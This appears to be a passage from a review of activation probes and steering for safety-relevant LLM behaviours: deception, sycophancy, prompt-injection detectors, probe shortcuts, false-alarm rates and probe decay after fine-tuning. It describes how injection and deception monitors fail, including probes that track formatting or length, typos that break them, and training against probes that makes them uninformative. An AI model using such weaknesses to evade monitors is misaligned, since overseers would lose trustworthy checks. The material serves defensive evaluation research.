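Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested detection and steering of deception, sycophancy and awareness that a situation is high-stakes in Llama-3.1-8B, using data that differed from the training examples. The best probe for each behaviour had an AUROC between 0.976 and 1.000 on held-out examples from the training data. On the new data, the best probes scored 0.879 for sycophancy and 0.774 for high-stakes awareness.

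For deception, the result depended on how the new data differed from the training data. The best AUROC was 0.992 on a set where, as in training, the same answer was honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt. It was only 0.706 on a set where the honest and deceptive answers were worded differently.

The researchers measured steering in two ways. They steered the model while it read a conversation and asked it whether the behaviour was present. They also had the steered model write a reply, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. A steering strength of 1 moves the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it.

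For high stakes, the strongest steering shifted the model's yes-or-no judgement by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, but raised the rating of its replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, steering with the difference of means at a strength of 1 raised the rating of replies from about 1 to 9.42, but made the model less likely to call a conversation sycophantic. The replies' coherence was only 4.17 out of 10, compared with 9.21 at half the strength.

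Each rating is an average of 24 replies, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings. Still, the differences are large enough to show that a developer can't rely on the model's judgement of a conversation instead of checking what it writes. The study only tested steering meant to induce these behaviours, whereas a developer would usually want to suppress deception and sycophancy.

Logistic regression gave the best detector of deception and high stakes on new data, but steering with the difference of means changed the model's judgement most. Sycophancy showed the reverse, with a difference of means detecting best and a form of logistic regression steering best. This reversal may not be real, because Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the direction that detected sycophancy best.

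The best layers for detection and steering also differed, which is a problem for gates. High stakes were easiest to detect at layer 20, but steering had the most effect at layers 6 to 10. By the time a probe at layer 20 has scored a token, the model has passed the layers where steering works best. The software would have to process the prompt twice, first to score it and then to steer it, or steer only later tokens.

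## What the cases share and what tests a retrofit should pass

A steering vector that works on most inputs is only one part of a retrofit, so a developer also has to test the probe, the gate and its threshold before relying on the system. The table compares the main cases on the five claims listed in the first section. Its figures come from Balp-Straffon and colleagues for instruction priority; Dong and colleagues for planted commands; Kumaran, Daw and colleagues for abstention; Obeso and colleagues for invented names; Kialy and colleagues for register; Lee, Padhi and colleagues for CAST; Kramár and colleagues for Gemini; and Cunningham and colleagues for Claude.

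| Case | Best reading, and baseline | Effect of acting on it | Side effects | New inputs tested | Models | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction priority | Balanced accuracy 0.97; metadata 0.80 | 53% of intact answers obey the system, up from 13% | Repetition at high strengths | New kinds of conflict, near guessing | 3 read, 1 steered | None reported |
| Planted commands | AUROC 0.93 to 0.98; no metadata baseline | Attack success 47% to 3% on Qwen3-8B | Up to 6 points fewer tasks completed | New jobs, attack wordings, system prompts | 8 read, 5 defended | Not this probe |
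| Abstention | AUROC 0.59; answer probabilities 0.62 | Abstention rate anywhere from 7% to 67% | Withholds as many right answers as wrong ones | New questions of the same kind | 1 | None reported |
| Invented names | AUROC 0.91 with adapter; linear probe 0.87 | More accurate answers when the model does answer | Loses about half of the right answers | Mathematics | 2 in detail | None reported |
| Register | 10 features shared by three languages; 0.7 by chance | Formality 0.55 to 0.25 | 10% of texts switch language | Six new languages | 1 | None reported |
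| CAST | Not reported separately | Refuses 70–91% of harmful prompts, up from 19–81% | Refuses 2–7% of harmless ones | New topics, for a one-topic gate | 7 | None reported |
| Gemini | Weighted error 2.5%; Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0% | Not tested | Flags 0.7% of ordinary short requests | Long inputs, conversations, jailbreaks | 2 | Yes |
| Claude | Close to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5 | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | Refuses 0.05% of traffic | Outside attackers, a month of traffic | 1 | Shadow run, then a similar probe |

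Live use may be wider than the table shows. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 as evidence that the company runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. None of the cases in live use involves steering.

Of the three signals, instruction priority and certainty have true labels, although someone has to mark the model's answers to find out which are right. Register has only people's judgements, so a probe that agrees with one rater much more closely than other people do has probably learned that rater's habits.

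A detector for planted commands must raise very few false alarms because such commands are rare, and it must withstand deliberate attacks because attackers try to evade it. A certainty gate can tolerate more false alarms, since wrong answers are common and nobody disguises them.

### Finding out what a probe responds to

The simplest check is to train the probe on shuffled labels. If it still beats guessing on held-out examples, the setup is flawed, perhaps because the training and test data contain near-copies of the same prompt. But a flawed probe can easily pass this check. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that looks at screenshots of web pages and chooses the next action. Some screenshots had a banner containing a planted command. The probe separated these from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998, while a version trained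 on shuffled labels scored 0.492, no better than guessing.

The researchers then replaced each command with gibberish in the same font, colour and position. The original probe separated the gibberish from clean pages just as well (AUROC 0.998), but couldn't separate it from real commands (0.489). So it had mostly learned to detect a banner with writing on it. It also ranked real commands above harmless instructions in the same banners (0.718), so it may respond partly to meaning. The test set had only 20 browsing sessions, which is too few to be sure.

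A good control therefore changes the signal and keeps everything else the same. Kale and Vishwanath built such controls for the exposure probes of Dong and colleagues, which estimate whether an agent has just read a planted command. In the original test, the harmless examples were other moments from the same attacked runs. Commands arrived at predictable points and made the tool output longer, so a probe could do well by tracking position and length. On six open models, a classifier that used only seven numbers about the conversation, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

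Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with other text at the same point of the same task. The table gives the median percentage flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Only the last row should be flagged.

| Text the agent has just read | Standard probe | Retrained probe | Standard, new applications | Retrained, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same tool output without the command | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
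| A harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| The command as plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The retrained probe's training data included the first two kinds of harmless text, matched to each attack. Adding clean examples from the same points as the attacks cut false alarms on clean text from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number from other points cut them only to 45%. But in applications outside its training data, the retrained version missed many more plain-text commands at this threshold.

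The same idea works for other signals. Bajwa and Poesio trained their sycophancy probes on data in which 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agreed with a user who was right. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would wrongly label those replies sycophantic.

A developer should also test a classifier that uses only the text, since it needs no access to activations. In Kale and Vishwanath's study, a simple word-count classifier trained on the matched data separated attacks from clean text at least as well as the probe. But with thresholds set on the training applications, it caught 38% of successful attacks in new applications, compared with 82% for the probe. With thresholds set on each new application's ordinary traffic, it caught 87% and the probe caught 74%.

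The size of a probe's advantage over a text classifier also depends on the test set. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, a benchmark in which safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The probes beat text classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from other collections. They also flagged 29 to 42% of a set of prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

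### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, fixed across sentences, and trained probes to predict those tags. A probe can do this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

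Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task are therefore poor evidence that it found any grammar the linear probe missed. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

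*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one tag in the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which penalises memorisation without a separate control task.

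For a retrofit, the most useful control preserves the shortcut that the developer suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes such a control for position in a chain of reasoning. The researchers shuffled the real labels only among activations from the same position, so a control probe could still learn that some positions succeed more often, but nothing else about success. The real probes' AUROCs were higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

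Researchers could do the same for instruction priority by training a control probe on outcomes shuffled within each conflict and direction. The control probe could still use the topic and any fixed preference for one of the two instructions, so its score would be a stricter baseline for the original probe's 0.97 than the metadata classifier's 0.80.

### Holding out whole datasets

These controls only cover shortcuts that someone has thought of. Testing on a dataset from a different source can reveal others. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 attacks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. With the usual random split, a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest, the AUROC fell to 0.912. This means the probe wrongly ranked 8.8% of pairs of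 one positive and one negative example, up from 0.4%. Across four models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying the dataset was often enough to predict the label. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from sparse autoencoder features 96.6% of the time. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on the mixed datasets, so the one-sided datasets don't fully explain the drop. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, didn't close the gap.

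At the same false positive rate, Fomin's probes still beat several ready-made text classifiers on indirect attacks and attacks on agents. Probes are therefore still worth pursuing despite the lower score, though that score is the one to report. Fomin also points out that Abdelnabi and colleagues tested on kinds of attack left out of training, but took their training and test examples from the same datasets. The AUROCs of 0.994 or more that Abdelnabi and colleagues report are probably too optimistic for text from new sources.

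Developers should test a priority probe on whole kinds of conflict held out of its training, a certainty probe on new subjects and question formats, and a register probe on new languages and topics. They should also vary the formatting for all three. Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probe flagged 11% of harmless notices in the format it had trained on, but 49% of harmless notices in two other attack formats.

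A retrofit should be tested separately on long inputs, because the averaging probe missed nearly every long attack on Gemini. It should also be tested on text with typos, since *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos can break probes. The test attacks should include subtle ones. Gupta and Tembey cite WAInjectBench, a benchmark on which existing detectors did much worse when attacks on web agents contained no explicit instruction.

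### What the error rates mean in use

A gate with good error rates can still be wrong most of the time it fires. If a share π of inputs are targets, and the gate flags a share d of the targets and a share f of everything else, the share of its flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to a rare target, such as a request for help with a weapon, and to a common one, a wrong answer.

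| | Rare target | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 1 in 10,000 | 20% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 10% |
| Targets flagged, per million inputs | 90 | 140,000 |
| Other inputs flagged, per million | 500 | 80,000 |
| Flags that are right | 15% | 64% |

The gate for wrong answers has worse error rates, but a larger share of its flags are correct because wrong answers are common. For half of the flags on the rare target to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

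Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. It's fine for triggering a second check that takes few resources, but a gate that banned users would ban more than five innocent people for every guilty one. If the flags instead mark likely wrong answers, the software could replace each flagged answer with "I don't know". Out of 1,000 answers, 780 would remain and 60 of those would be wrong, so accuracy would rise from 80% to 92%, but users would never see 80 right answers.

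Second checks can add up to many hours. Kale and Vishwanath calculated that if 1% of tool outputs contained an attack, then at a threshold of 0.5 their standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to a second check, and their retrained probe would send 74,000. At one second each, these checks would take 88 and 21 hours respectively. Even if the probes caught every attack, only 3% of the standard probe's checks and 14% of the retrained probe's would involve an attack. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary tool outputs in the training applications, the two probes needed about the same number of checks in those applications, but the retrained probe caught 95% of successful attacks and the standard one 79%. This difference came mostly from a better-fitted classifier rather than the matched data.

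When a gate controls steering, the errors of both parts combine. If the gate fires on 90% of targets and steering works on 53% of those, the system changes 48% of the targets. If a developer has measured the two rates separately, the true figure could be from 43% to 53%, depending on how much the inputs the gate misses overlap with those steering fails on. The gain is smaller if the model sometimes behaves as intended without steering. Llama-3.1-8B already obeyed the system prompt in 13% of answers without steering, so a gate that fired on 90% of conflicts would raise obedience by only about 36 points.

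### How many test cases are enough

A small test can't support a claim about a very low false positive rate. If a gate raises no false alarms in n independent trials, the highest true rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. Supporting a claim of 0.05% takes about 6,000 trials with no false alarms. The trials also have to be independent, which 3,000 small variations on ten prompts would not be. Li and colleagues' test set had about 200 clean steps, but they came from just 20 browsing sessions. If the results within a session always agreed, a test with no false alarms would show only that the true rate was probably below 14%.

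Detection rates, by contrast, are hard to measure on real traffic because it contains so few targets. If 1 request in 10,000 is a target, a million requests contain about 100 targets. If the gate caught 90 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 83 to 94%, and someone would have to search the other requests to find the ten it missed. A developer therefore needs a separate collection of targets to measure detection.

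### Results for each input and general ability

Because a vector can push some inputs the wrong way, developers should run every test input with and without the retrofit and count how many answers it repairs and how many it breaks. Suppose it repairs 60 answers out of 1,000 and breaks 45. Accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points, but the retrofit has broken three answers for every four it repaired. The improvement may also be due to chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six if repairs and breakages were equally likely.

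Tests of general ability should include the gate, because its false alarms determine how much harm the steering does. If a gate fires on 2% of ordinary requests and steering spoils half of those answers, 1% of ordinary answers suffer. A gate may fire much more often on particular kinds of request, as CAST's seems to have done on school mathematics problems, so developers should report results for each kind separately. They should also count broken or repetitive answers as failures instead of removing them from the score.

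### Probes after a model update

Passing all these tests shows only that a retrofit works on the version of the model that was tested. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and kept them fixed while the models changed. After quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, only 0.8 to 3.3% of the probes lost 0.05 or more in AUROC, depending on the method. The share was 43% after LoRA fine-tuning and 54% after LoRA fine-tuning on a quantized model.

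The damage depended heavily on the signal. Across all updates, 57% of probes for private information lost that much, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Duan didn't test instruction priority, certainty or register. AUROC can also understate the harm. The median probe for high-stakes situations lost only 0.014 in AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the median share of targets caught fell by 12 percentage points.

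Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the signal had usually moved to a different direction rather than disappeared. In a smaller set of tests, Duan fixed all 111 stale probes that needed repair by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without using labels. Combining retrofits is therefore risky, since a LoRA added to improve one behaviour could spoil a probe that monitors another.

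Tsatsos found much less damage. Probes trained on four base models worked about as well on chat and reasoning models derived from those base models. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The cosine of 30° is 0.87, so after a rotation of that size the old probe still keeps 87% of the separation between the classes, if the direction has turned towards one along which prompts barely vary.

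The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. Tsatsos used the training data to select the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers and found failures concentrated in certain combinations of layer and signal. Probes may also hold up unusually well on XSTest, since Duan's most stable probes used it too. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports clear losses on XSTest after fine-tuning on refusals, so the dataset can't fully explain the disagreement.

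Until researchers resolve this, developers should repeat the tests and reset the threshold after any fine-tuning. A correctness probe also needs newly marked answers. Training the model against a probe may also make the probe uninformative, so *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests refitting probes as the model changes.
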